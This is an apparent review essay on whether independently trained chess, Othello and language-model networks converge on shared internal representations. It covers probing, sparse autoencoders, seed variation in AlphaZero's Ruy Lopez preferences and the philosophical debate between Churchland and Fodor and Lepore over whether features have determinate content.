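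Probes could also predict where the opponent's replies would land, but intervening on those squares had little direct effect when no other move landed there. The network may contain this information without using it directly to choose a move, or the method may have missed an indirect effect.

All of this evidence comes from one Leela network. Cruz used the version that Jenner and colleagues had adjusted to use only the current position. Sandmann and colleagues also used this network to study puzzles whose solution the late layers override. The three papers make a strong case that the network looks ahead in some positions, but they don't show how often training produces such a network.

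### Tracing whole computations in Leela

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela transformer, and reports a partial match. The paper replaces each part of the network with a sparse approximation. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what the layer computes instead of just reconstructing its activations. Researchers can then switch individual features on or off and follow the effects through the network.

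In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. One feature responds to squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was inactive on h7, which no rook defended. When the researchers copied its activity there from a neighbouring square, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%. The paper suggests that BT4 had been giving too much weight to defence.

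The paper also reports recovering the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described, along with more of the computation behind it. This is the closest thing to a replication in another Leela network, but it comes from an illustrative example, not the same experiment on thousands of puzzles. The two networks also may not have independent training histories, because Leela networks often learn from each other's games.

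Researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves in a position. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7.05%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was 1.63%. If two moves in the same network and position depend on such different features, a comparison of two networks has to look at the same move in both, or a difference between the moves could look like a difference between the networks.

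### Two Chessformers with different goals

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one architecture to train networks for different purposes. Leela-CF learned to play strong chess from games that an earlier Leela transformer played against itself. Maia-3 learned from human games on the website Lichess to predict the move a player of a given rating would make. Its largest version predicts the player's move correctly 57.1% of the time.

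Comparing these two networks comes close to an experiment that could separate the need to win from other causes of agreement. The networks have nearly the same design, but their training games and goals differ. A feature found in both would be hard to explain by shared games or a shared aim of winning, although the architecture could still be responsible.

Monroe and colleagues haven't compared the internal concepts of the chess networks Maia-3 and Leela-CF. They extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, including some for forks and pins, but for Leela-CF they showed how one attention head behaves. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

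In Chessformer networks, attention has one part that depends on the contents of the squares and another, called the geometric bias, that the network generates from the whole position. Monroe and colleagues measured both in Maia-3 over 30,000 positions. For a given square, the geometric bias was much more similar from one position to the next (average correlation 0.77) than the content-based part was (0.23). The architecture therefore gives every Chessformer network a built-in place to store how pieces move. If Leela-CF and Maia-3 both have attention patterns shaped like a rook's moves, their shared design may explain much of the similarity.

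*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* shows that even a single network can rely on attention heads at different depths, depending on the skill level it imitates. It studies a version of Maia-3 with eight layers and 23 million weights, which takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can change the skill level without changing the weights. The paper switches off each attention head in turn, measures how much this affects a move, and calculates the average depth of the heads that matter. For knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper. Two copies of the same network given different ratings could therefore appear to compute forks at different depths.

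The paper says initial results suggest the same shift in the versions with 5 million and 79 million weights, but it gives no data for them. Data from all three versions would help show whether the shift depends on the network's size, although all three learned from human games.

### What recurs across chess networks

The most common finding in these papers is that chess networks compute where pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into a small number of patterns without using any chess concepts. Some of these patterns showed the diagonal moves available to each side, with short moves in the first layer and longer ones in later layers. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in Leela that follow individual pieces. BT4 has a feature that is active only on squares its own knight can reach, and Maia-3 has a head whose attention follows knight moves.

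The similarity is unlikely to come from one architecture or set of games, because these networks include convolutional and transformer designs and learned from both self-play and human games. But this is also the similarity we should most expect, because a network has to give probabilities to legal moves, and the rules determine which moves are legal. We can infer little from it about whether networks share concepts that the rules don't require, such as a particular way of judging king safety. The papers describe these features in words and pictures, and none measures how closely one network's features match another's.

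These studies also don't measure the representational similarity of two Leela networks or two KataGo networks that differ only in their seeds. The only comparison between seeds in the chess and Go research described here is of the two AlphaZero runs, and it relied on probing.

### Seven language models that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs caught in a line between two of their own. Four squares start full, so a game is a list of up to 60 moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models to continue such lists: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They wanted to test, without relying on probes as earlier research had, whether models that learn only from moves develop a representation of the board.

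Unlike chess and Go networks, Othello models never receive the board. If two of them both represent it, each must have worked it out from the moves rather than copied it from its input. But the models learned to predict the next move in a game, and Yuan and Søgaard scored them on whether their predicted moves were legal, not whether they were good. Agreement between them is therefore better evidence of shared knowledge of the rules than of shared strategy.

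Yuan and Søgaard took the activations from each model's final decoder layer and looked for a linear map W that brings one model's activations F₁ as close as possible to another's, F₂, by minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. They did this in two ways:

- With paired data, they told the method which activations came from the same point in the same game. They used 1,000 games to fit the map by repeated Procrustes alignment.
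- Without paired data, the method received two unlabelled collections of activations. A small extra network tried to tell which model each activation came from, and the map changed until this became difficult. Procrustes alignment then refined the result.

They scored each alignment by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two activations point in the same direction and 0% when they are at right angles. They used one set of games from real players and another of synthetic games that follow the rules. The scores cover seven pairs of models:

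| Models | Real games, paired | Synthetic games, paired | Real games, unpaired | Synthetic games, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | 81.4% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| BART and T5 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| BART and Mistral | 88.0% | 79.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 80.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 72.6% |
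| Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models converge on similar representations of the game despite their different architectures. The scores look high, but it is hard to tell how much learning Othello contributes to them.

Part of the problem is that the aligned models hadn't mastered the rules. When trained on the full set of nearly 24 million synthetic games, all seven models chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. But the alignment scores come from models trained on only 20,000 games. The six models in the table chose an illegal move 26.8% to 37.8% of the time on synthetic games and 14.8% to 17.7% of the time on real games. If these scores reflect a shared representation of the board, the models that shared it often got the legal moves wrong.

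The paper also reports no alignment scores for untrained models. This matters because cosine similarity can be high for reasons unrelated to the game. Suppose every activation in each model is the sum of a part of length 3 that is constant across positions and a part of length 1 that varies. A rotation can line up the constant parts of the two models. Even if the varying parts are then at right angles to each other and to the constant parts, the cosine similarity is still 0.9. Subtracting each model's average activation first would reduce it to zero.

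Even the varying part could match without the models representing the board. Every model receives a list that grows by one move each turn, so they could match just by representing how many moves have been played. Comparing each activation only with others from the same move number would control for this, much as comparing chess positions with the same material would control for material.

The choice of the final layer is another concern, because two models that predict similar moves will tend to have related activations there, whatever happens in earlier layers. Yuan and Søgaard also compared all the layers of GPT-2 and Flan-T5 and found especially high similarity at layer 11 of 12, as we would expect if much of the similarity came from the models predicting similar moves.

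The unpaired method scored higher than the paired one in five of the 14 comparisons, even though paired data gives strictly more information. For BART and Mistral on synthetic games, it scored 97.2% against the paired method's 79.1%. This may be because the refinement step selects the activations that already match best and fits the map to them. The paper's written algorithm appears to calculate the final score on these selected pairs, which would inflate it, although the text describes the score as an average over the test set. A clearer measure would be how often an activation's closest match in the other model comes from the same position.

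Yuan and Søgaard write that they trained only a small set of added weights for Mistral and Llama 2, keeping the rest fixed, and that the models in the alignment had no earlier training on language. If both statements apply to these two models, most of their weights were still random, and the highest score in the table belongs to a pair that includes a largely untrained Mistral.

Finally, the paper reports no repeated seeds, so we can't tell which differences between the scores are meaningful. Llama 2 and Mistral have similar designs, but their scores are among the lowest, while GPT-2 and BART are built differently and reach 93.1%. Architecture may matter little, or the scores may vary a lot between training runs. Training GPT-2 on the same games from several seeds would show how similar two models of the same design are. Yuan and Søgaard's fully trained models, which almost never choose an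 illegal move, would be better for comparing designs.

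## Where do independently trained networks differ?

Independently trained networks differ most clearly in the moves they play. McGrath and colleagues found many opening positions where separate AlphaZero runs converged on different moves, although the concept plots for the two runs they probed look alike. It is harder to establish whether the networks differ in what they represent, because some of the tools for finding internal features produce different results when applied twice to the same network.

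### Four answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez opening begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black can reply with 3...a6, which attacks the bishop, or with 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which attacks White's pawn on e4. For many years, players considered the Berlin slightly worse, but Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many players now consider the two moves equally good.

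McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four seeds and recorded the policy's probabilities in this position after a million training steps:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 together | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.5% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 0.7% |
| Centre | 92.8% | 2.0% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Right | 88.9% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 1.3% |
| Additional | 7.7% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 1.3% |

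These are the network's probabilities before any search, so the full program might play the moves at different rates.

Each run favors one of the two main replies by at least 11 to 1, but two runs favor one reply and two favor the other. All four give the two replies a combined 93% to 95% of the probability, and none gives 3...Bc5 more than 1.3%. McGrath and colleagues take the even split between runs as support for the human view that neither move gives a definite advantage.

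Two of the four runs chose the Berlin. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all runs that would choose it is about 7% to 93%.

It isn't clear whether the two runs with matching concept plots disagree here. McGrath and colleagues identify those runs as seeds 3 and 1, but label the runs in this comparison only by their position in a figure. If both are among these four runs, they could be any of six pairs, four of which have opposite preferences.

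The runs look more alike on White's first move. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely the policy spreads its probability across moves by calculating its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of move i. White has 20 legal first moves, so a policy that treats them all equally has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy in three runs had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves. First moves in top-level human games at the end of the twentieth century had an entropy of 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's entropy stays higher because it trains on deliberately randomised games.

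Similar entropies are weak evidence that the runs agree, because entropy doesn't depend on which moves get the probability. A run that gives 60% to 1.e4 can have the same entropy as one that gives 60% to 1.d4. McGrath and colleagues describe a marked preference for 1.d4 late in training, but they warn against overinterpreting it because the training games are quick and partly random.

### How a small preference could grow

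McGrath and colleagues didn't test why individual runs come to prefer one of two nearly equal moves so strongly, but the training loop may explain it.

Suppose that early in training, the policy gives 3...a6 a probability of 52% and 3...Nf6 48%, ignoring all other moves. The search divides its simulations between them according to the policy and to how good each move looks. If the two look equally good, their visits roughly match the policy, and training on those visits barely changes it. But if 3...a6 looks slightly better, it gets slightly more than 52% of the visits. Training then shifts the policy towards this larger share, and the next search starts from the updated policy.

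The program that generates the games gets new weights every 1,000 steps. Suppose each update multiplies the odds in favour of 3...a6 by 1.05. After 50 updates, or 50,000 steps, initial odds of 1.08 to 1 would rise to about 12 to 1, a probability of over 92%. So a run can develop a strong preference for a move from a slight bias, as long as the updates keep favouring that move.

The difference could be due to luck. The network learns to evaluate positions from the results of its games, and early in training, those games are full of blunders. If Black happens to win a few more of the games that begin with 3...a6, the network will rate that move more highly for a while. In another run, Black might happen to do better with 3...Nf6.

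Later training might not correct this, because the network rarely plays a move it underrates and so gets few results that could raise the evaluation. It plays an overrated move often, and the results bring the evaluation down. The learning rate also starts at 0.2 and drops tenfold after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps, so later games change the weights much less. In the run whose choices McGrath and colleagues plotted in detail, the Berlin became dominant after around 100,000 steps. A run that mostly opens with 1.d4 will also rarely reach the Ruy Lopez.

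To avoid neglecting moves, AlphaZero chooses moves partly at random in the opening and mixes random noise into the policy before searching, with a weight of 25%. Black has 30 legal moves after 3.Bb5, so the noise adds an average of about 0.8% to each. In the run that gives 3...a6 only 2.0%, the move's probability in the search would average about 2.3% after mixing. If visits followed these probabilities, 3...a6 would get around 19 of the 800 simulations. The move stays in the training data, but in small amounts.

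One could test this explanation by copying a run at several checkpoints and continuing each copy with different random games. If copies made at 20,000 steps split between the two replies, while copies made at 150,000 steps all kept the original run's preference, the choice must have become fixed between those two checkpoints.

It is less clear whether the runs also differ in their concepts. The main line of the Berlin leads to an endgame without queens, in which Black can no longer castle and has the bishop pair but doubled pawns. A run that plays the Berlin often will train on more of these positions, and might learn to evaluate the bishop pair differently in them. But the two runs could represent the positions similarly and differ only in the weights that turn those representations into a probability for each move. An ordinary sample of human games would contain few of these endgames, so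 matching plots from probes tested on such a sample can't rule out a difference there.

### The same rules learned from different games

Networks can also differ because they learned from different sets of games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the two original Othello-GPT models, each with eight layers, on different datasets. One model learned from 80% of a set of about 140,000 human championship games, and the other learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

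The model trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained model.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from each layer whether a square was empty, black or white. The probes had one hidden layer of their own. Here are their error rates:

| Layer | Untrained | Championship games | Synthetic games |
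|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 25.8% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 12.4% | 4.6% |

Both trained models encode much more about the board than the untrained one, but the board is easiest to decode at layer 4 in the championship model and at layer 7 in the synthetic model. This could be because they predict different kinds of moves. Predicting random moves depends mainly on knowing which moves are legal, which requires an accurate representation of the board. Predicting an expert's move also requires estimating which legal move is best, and the championship model may use its later layers for that.

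The synthetic model also learned from nearly 180 times as many games, which is probably the main reason for the difference in illegal moves. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their models on only 20,000 games, the models made fewer illegal moves on real games than on synthetic ones. Li and colleagues also removed one of the four possible first moves from the synthetic data, and with it a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on 20 million of the remaining games still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so the exact selection of games seems to matter little when there are enough of them.

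To find out why the board is easiest to decode at different depths, researchers could train a model on about 112,000 random games, the same number the championship model learned from. If the board were also easiest to decode at layer 4 in this new model, expert play wouldn't be the reason for the difference. Training each model from several seeds would show how much the best layer for decoding varies by chance.

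### Two board representations in one network

Even a single network can represent the same board in different ways. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained Othello models on games written in several notations. They wanted to know when a multilingual language model represents the same meaning in the same way across languages, and used Othello because the board state is the same in every notation.

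The training games were written in three kinds of notation. Atomic notations use a single symbol for each move, split notations use one to three symbols, and compositional notations use one symbol for the column and another for the row. Each game appeared in only one notation, chosen at random.

To test whether the network represented the board in the same way for two notations, Hua and colleagues trained a probe at layer 6 on games written in one and applied it to games written in the other. They also varied the number of anchors, which are moves written with the same symbol in both notations. The table gives the share of squares that the probe predicted correctly in the new notation, averaged over three seeds:

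| Notations | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Atomic and split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| Atomic and compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

When a network is trained on two notations without anchors, almost nothing a probe learns from one notation transfers to the other. The probe does about as well as always guessing "empty", which is right for roughly half the squares on average. The network still encodes the board in both notations. In one such model, a probe tested on the notation it was trained on got 96.5% of squares right, so the network had computed the same facts twice and stored them in different forms.

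This result is more surprising than it would be for two separate networks, whose units have no fixed correspondence. In Hua and colleagues' models, both notations pass through the same weights, and a single board representation would be enough for both, but gradient descent didn't produce one without help.

A few shared symbols, or anchors, were enough to change this. When one notation shared four symbols with each of two others, those two also became aligned with each other, with 97% accuracy, even though they had no symbols in common.

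In models trained on 20 notations without anchors, the notations formed clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. Hua and colleagues found it hard to control which notations would cluster together. All the notations followed the same rules, and each training game got its notation at random, so the clusters can't come from a systematic difference in the rules or the games.

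Interventions gave similar results. Hua and colleagues used a probe to edit the network's activations as if a disc had changed, then counted the mistakes in its predicted legal moves for the edited board. In a model with unaligned notations, edits with the right notation's probe led to 0.28 mistakes on average, while edits with the other notation's probe led to 2.75, no better than the 2.68 expected with no edit. In an aligned model, the two probes led to 0.19 and 0.20 mistakes.

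How similar two networks appear can depend on the scoring rule. Some probes recovered the board almost perfectly in the other notation, but with black and white reversed. Hua and colleagues counted these as aligned, since a board with its colours reversed contains the same information. Under a stricter rule, they would have counted as near-total failures to transfer.

Two systems can encode the board similarly and still differ in how they turn it into a move. Hua and colleagues trained some models on games that all began with the same three moves, then trained them further on varied games in only one notation. Predictions in the other notation got worse, even in models with eight anchors, where the board representations were well aligned. Learning did carry over when the models had to write their predictions in one common notation, whichever notation the input used.

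### When the tool varies

Researchers found the differences described so far by comparing networks' outputs or by probing for a property chosen in advance. To find unknown concepts, they need a method that doesn't require them to specify the features first. The most common is a sparse autoencoder, but its results vary for reasons unrelated to the network.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a chess network uses a single number for two rare properties, so that a threat to the queen raises it and a pinned knight lowers it. If the two hardly ever occur together, a positive value means a threat and a negative value means a pin. A decoder that treats positive and negative values differently can recover both properties,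 but a linear probe can't, and it will explain only half the variance of each if they are independent and vary equally.

A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations z into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs z from that list:

f = ReLU(Wz + b), and ẑ = Σₖ fₖdₖ + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each dₖ is a direction in the space of activations, and together these directions form a dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

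‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest values of f. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one property of the position, such as a pinned knight.

Many dictionaries can fit the same network equally well. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, using no more than two at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that works equally well, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. A researcher who trained both dictionaries would find no matching features, even though the activations are exactly the same.

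Real dictionaries also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds learn mostly different features, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on transcoders, which, like the sparse approximations of BT4, imitate what a layer computes. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the transcoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if the directions it reads from and writes to both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder.

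| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Shared features that match a single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared features. At every size except the largest, most of these features matched one of the layer's own neurons, which were already fixed before any transcoder was trained.

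Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many of the features that didn't match a neuron had barely learned. In transcoders that keep only the most active features, these features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their own random starting directions, compared with close to zero for features that did match a neuron. Starting the transcoder at the neurons' directions instead raised the share of features whose reading direction resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with the language model unchanged.

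The unshared features may still be useful despite these results. The transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out. In a different type of transcoder, most active features moved well away from their starting directions, and many features recurred across seeds without matching a neuron. A cutoff of 0.7 can also miss agreement between groups of features, as in the circle example, where each dictionary's three directions span the same plane.

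A good evaluation score also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

All these measurements come from language models, so the proportions may not apply to game networks. But the underlying problem still applies, because the training objective doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for a chess network either. Researchers could retrain the dictionaries behind the features reported for BT4 and Maia-3 and check which features reappear. If features that match single neurons are the most stable in chess too, matching the units of two AlphaZero runs directly may be more reliable than matching their dictionaries.

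### Telling the two apart

Comparing two game networks with sparse autoencoders therefore requires at least two dictionaries per network. Suppose researchers train two on run A and two on run B, and count features as matching if they are active in the same positions, since directions in different networks aren't directly comparable. If 30% of the features in A's first dictionary have a match in A's second, and 27% have a match in one of B's, then nearly all the mismatch between the runs also appears between two dictionaries trained on A alone. If only 5% have a match in B's, the networks probably represent positions differently, at least in ways these dictionaries can detect.

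Board games allow a further check, because ordinary code can compute the true contents of every square. If network A's dictionary has features for pinned knights and network B's does not, researchers can train a probe for pinned knights on B's activations. A successful probe would show that B encodes the property and that its dictionary missed it.

The Ruy Lopez preferences need no such control, because the same network gives the same probabilities each time it receives the position. Since the runs shared their architecture and training settings, the difference between them must come from chance events during training. The difference between the two Othello models is also real, because their rates of illegal moves differ, and measuring those rates requires no probe. But the two models learned from different games, so this is little evidence about the effect of seeds. In Hua and colleagues'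 models, training produced separate representations of the same board even within one network, and the interventions confirm that the network's predictions depend on them.

No comparable result exists for the concepts of two AlphaZero runs. The best runs to compare would be two that answer the Ruy Lopez differently. Researchers could give both runs the same positions from the Berlin endgame, fit probes for the bishop pair and king safety, and transfer the probes between the runs with a map fitted on other positions. If the probes transferred on other positions but failed in this endgame, which one run regularly plays and the other avoids, that would tie a difference in representation to a known difference in play.

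## Would convergence show that internal features have determinate content?

Suppose researchers trained 50 AlphaZero networks from different random weights, and every one developed a feature that is active when the side to move has the bishop pair. This would rule out the feature being an accident of one training run. Would it also show that the feature represents the bishop pair, rather than some other property that usually goes with it? Philosophers debated much the same question in the 1990s about small networks that sorted colours, and most of their arguments also apply to networks that play board games.

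### The argument from robustness

The best argument that it would borrows from how scientists decide what is real. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a long tradition of using several means to "triangulate" on the existence and character of one phenomenon. Corfield (2008), in *Mathematical Robustness*, quotes Wimsatt's later definition that things are robust if we can detect, measure or derive them "in a variety of independent ways". His example is the moons of Jupiter, whose robustness was in dispute when Galileo invited astronomers to look through his telescope. A single telescope might have produced the specks of light itself, but this is much less plausible when telescopes of different designs show the same specks in the same places.

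On this analogy, each training run is an instrument and chess is what it measures. An interpreter who studies one network can choose among thousands of units and hundreds of concepts, so some unit will fit some concept by chance. A match in other networks is less likely to be chance, as long as the interpreter chose the concept before looking at them. Suppose a match would appear in 5% of new runs if the first match were a fluke, and in 80% if training tends to produce the feature. One match then favours the second explanation by 16 to 1, and three matches favour it by 4,096 to 1. If separately trained networks keep developing the same feature, the interpreter did not invent the property it tracks.

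The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but AlphaZero runs share an architecture, an input format and a training method, so they are more like telescopes from one workshop. Even if the runs were fully independent, their agreement might not show which property a feature represents, because several real properties may fit it equally well. Galileo's critics doubted that the moons existed, but there is no such doubt about the bishop pair, since a line of code can check whether a position has it.

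The 50 features might all represent having two bishops, or they might all represent having bishops on both colours of square. In ordinary games, the two properties hold in the same positions, so both hypotheses predict that the features will agree. Agreement across 50 runs therefore leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. Testing a single network in one position where the properties differ could provide more evidence for one over the other.

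### Can two networks share a content at all?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that what a network's state represents depends on the state's position in the space of activations. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* that some of Churchland's early examples assigned a property to each axis of the space, so that a unit's activation gave the degree to which that property was present. Two states had the same content if they occupied the same position.

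Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in a 1992 book that this works only if both networks have the same axes. Separately trained networks have different weights and may have different numbers of units. To decide that unit 3 in one network means the same as unit 5 in another, one must already know what sameness of meaning is, which the theory was supposed to explain.

By 1998, Churchland had revised the theory so that only relative positions matter. Townsend describes how this works for a network that sorts its inputs into categories. Averaging the activations for each category gives a typical point, and the distances between these points are supposed to reflect how similar the categories are. One can compare these distances across networks without matching their axes.

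Churchland relied on a measure from Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), which they followed with a fuller study in 2000. They give both networks the same m inputs and calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, which yields two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The score is the correlation between the two lists. For example, if the distances between three chess positions are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in the other, the score is 1, even if one network has ten times as many neurons. Like CKA, the measure is unaffected by rotation and overall scale.

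Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the inputs in four ways. Three encodings represented the same light measurements, as decimals, binary digits, or bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only each sample's three-digit number in a file that listed all the reds first, then the yellows, and so on. They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. In a second experiment, they used only light measurements and file numbers, and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, so the results cover those with three to ten.

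| Comparison | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same inputs, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Different versions of the light measurements | Above 0.8 |
| Different numbers of hidden units, light measurements | 0.93 on average |
| Different numbers of hidden units, file numbers | 0.93 on average |
| Light measurements and file numbers (second experiment) | About 0.3 |
| Hidden layer and its own input, light measurements | 0.23 on average |
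| Hidden layer and its own input, file numbers | 0.33 on average |

Laakso and Cottrell conclude that networks can represent the world in similar ways despite different "sensory organs" and different numbers of units, and they take this to answer the 1992 challenge. The low correlations with the input show that the networks weren't just copying it.

The evidence is stronger for size and starting weights than for inputs. Before any training, the decimal and bump inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The file numbers, which had almost nothing in common with the other inputs, also led to the least similar networks. Laakso and Cottrell think the 0.3 figure is most likely due to shorter training in the second experiment. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which pushes samples of one colour together in every network.

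The networks trained on file numbers also show why a high score wouldn't be enough to determine what a feature represents. Such a network receives a red sample only as a number from 1 to 115, so its "red" cluster might represent red or being near the start of the file. Even if its distances had matched those of the other networks perfectly, it would still be responding to positions in a list, while the others responded to light.

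Townsend extended the comparison to many more networks and found that agreement depends on the task. Networks that sorted colours arranged them consistently, in ways that matched human judgements of colour. Networks that recognised faces arranged the people differently from one another, and not always by intuitive resemblance. A network can name faces correctly without placing similar faces close together. If relative position determined content, some networks that recognise the same people equally well would have different concepts of them.

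### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Fodor and Lepore's main complaint in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) is that Churchland confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is one neuron's level of activity, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is the degree to which something has a property, such as hardness. Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares neural spaces. To reach a conclusion about content, Churchland also needs the premise that states with matching positions have matching contents, and Fodor and Lepore find no argument for it. They add that physicalism doesn't supply one. If thoughts are brain states, identical brain states have identical contents, but nothing follows about brain states that merely correspond under some mapping.

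Matching positions might not be enough even in a semantic space. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another agrees on all three but also has a dimension for how alive things are, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on every dimension they share, yet Fodor and Lepore doubt that the concepts are similar. In chess, two networks might relate the bishop pair to material and mobility in the same way, while only one of them also relates it to blocked pawns, which make bishops less useful. Comparing the networks on board positions without blocked pawns would miss this difference.

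Fodor and Lepore also argue that similar contents can't replace identical ones. Unlike terms with the same meaning, terms with similar meanings need not apply to the same things. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, for example, but a comatose person is still alive. High similarity scores raise the same difficulty. In the earlier bishop example, two single units had a CKA of about 0.9996 although they responded to different properties.

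Their last objection concerns function. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain causes the animal to flee. If the same neurons, connected in the same way, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might do something else or nothing at all. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related problem for representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that also compares patterns of similarity between responses. They show how mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain why studies disagree about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision.

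This reply refutes the claim that sharing content consists in having matching geometry, but matching geometry could still be evidence of shared content. If two colour networks receive measurements of light and arrange the samples alike, we can reasonably infer that both represent colours. But as the network trained on file numbers shows, this inference depends on knowing that both networks respond to light.

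Fodor and Lepore also make this point. As they read him, Churchland now accepts that the dimensions of a semantic space get their meanings from causal links to the world. They ask why the same shouldn't hold for everything else. If a dimension means red because red things affect it, a concept could mean dog because dogs affect it, and its position relative to other concepts wouldn't be needed to explain its meaning.

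### Two bishops, or bishops on both colours?

An imaginary test on two chess networks shows how agreement can leave content open, and how researchers could narrow it down.

A bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on squares of the same colour. Each player starts with one bishop on light squares and one on dark. A player can have two bishops on the same colour only by promoting a pawn to a bishop, which almost never happens. Two features could therefore match perfectly over a million ordinary positions even if one represents having two bishops and the other represents having bishops on both colours.

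To separate the candidates, researchers could take ordinary positions with the bishop pair and shift the light-squared bishop to a neighbouring dark square. The player would still have two bishops, but both would be on dark squares. As a control, researchers could move the same bishop to another light square, to see how much the feature changes just because a bishop has moved. They could also add a third bishop in another set of positions. The table shows when a feature should be active under each of four hypotheses.

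| What the feature represents | One light, one dark | Two dark | One light, two dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two bishops | Active | Active | Active |
| Exactly two bishops | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Bishops on both colours | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Exactly one bishop on each colour | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Ordinary games supply only the first column of positions, where all four hypotheses make the same prediction. Two kinds of constructed position are enough to distinguish the hypotheses. If one network's feature stayed active with two dark-squared bishops and the other's switched off, the features would differ despite matching perfectly on ordinary games. Running the same tests on a single network would show more about what its feature responds to than any number of additional ordinary positions.

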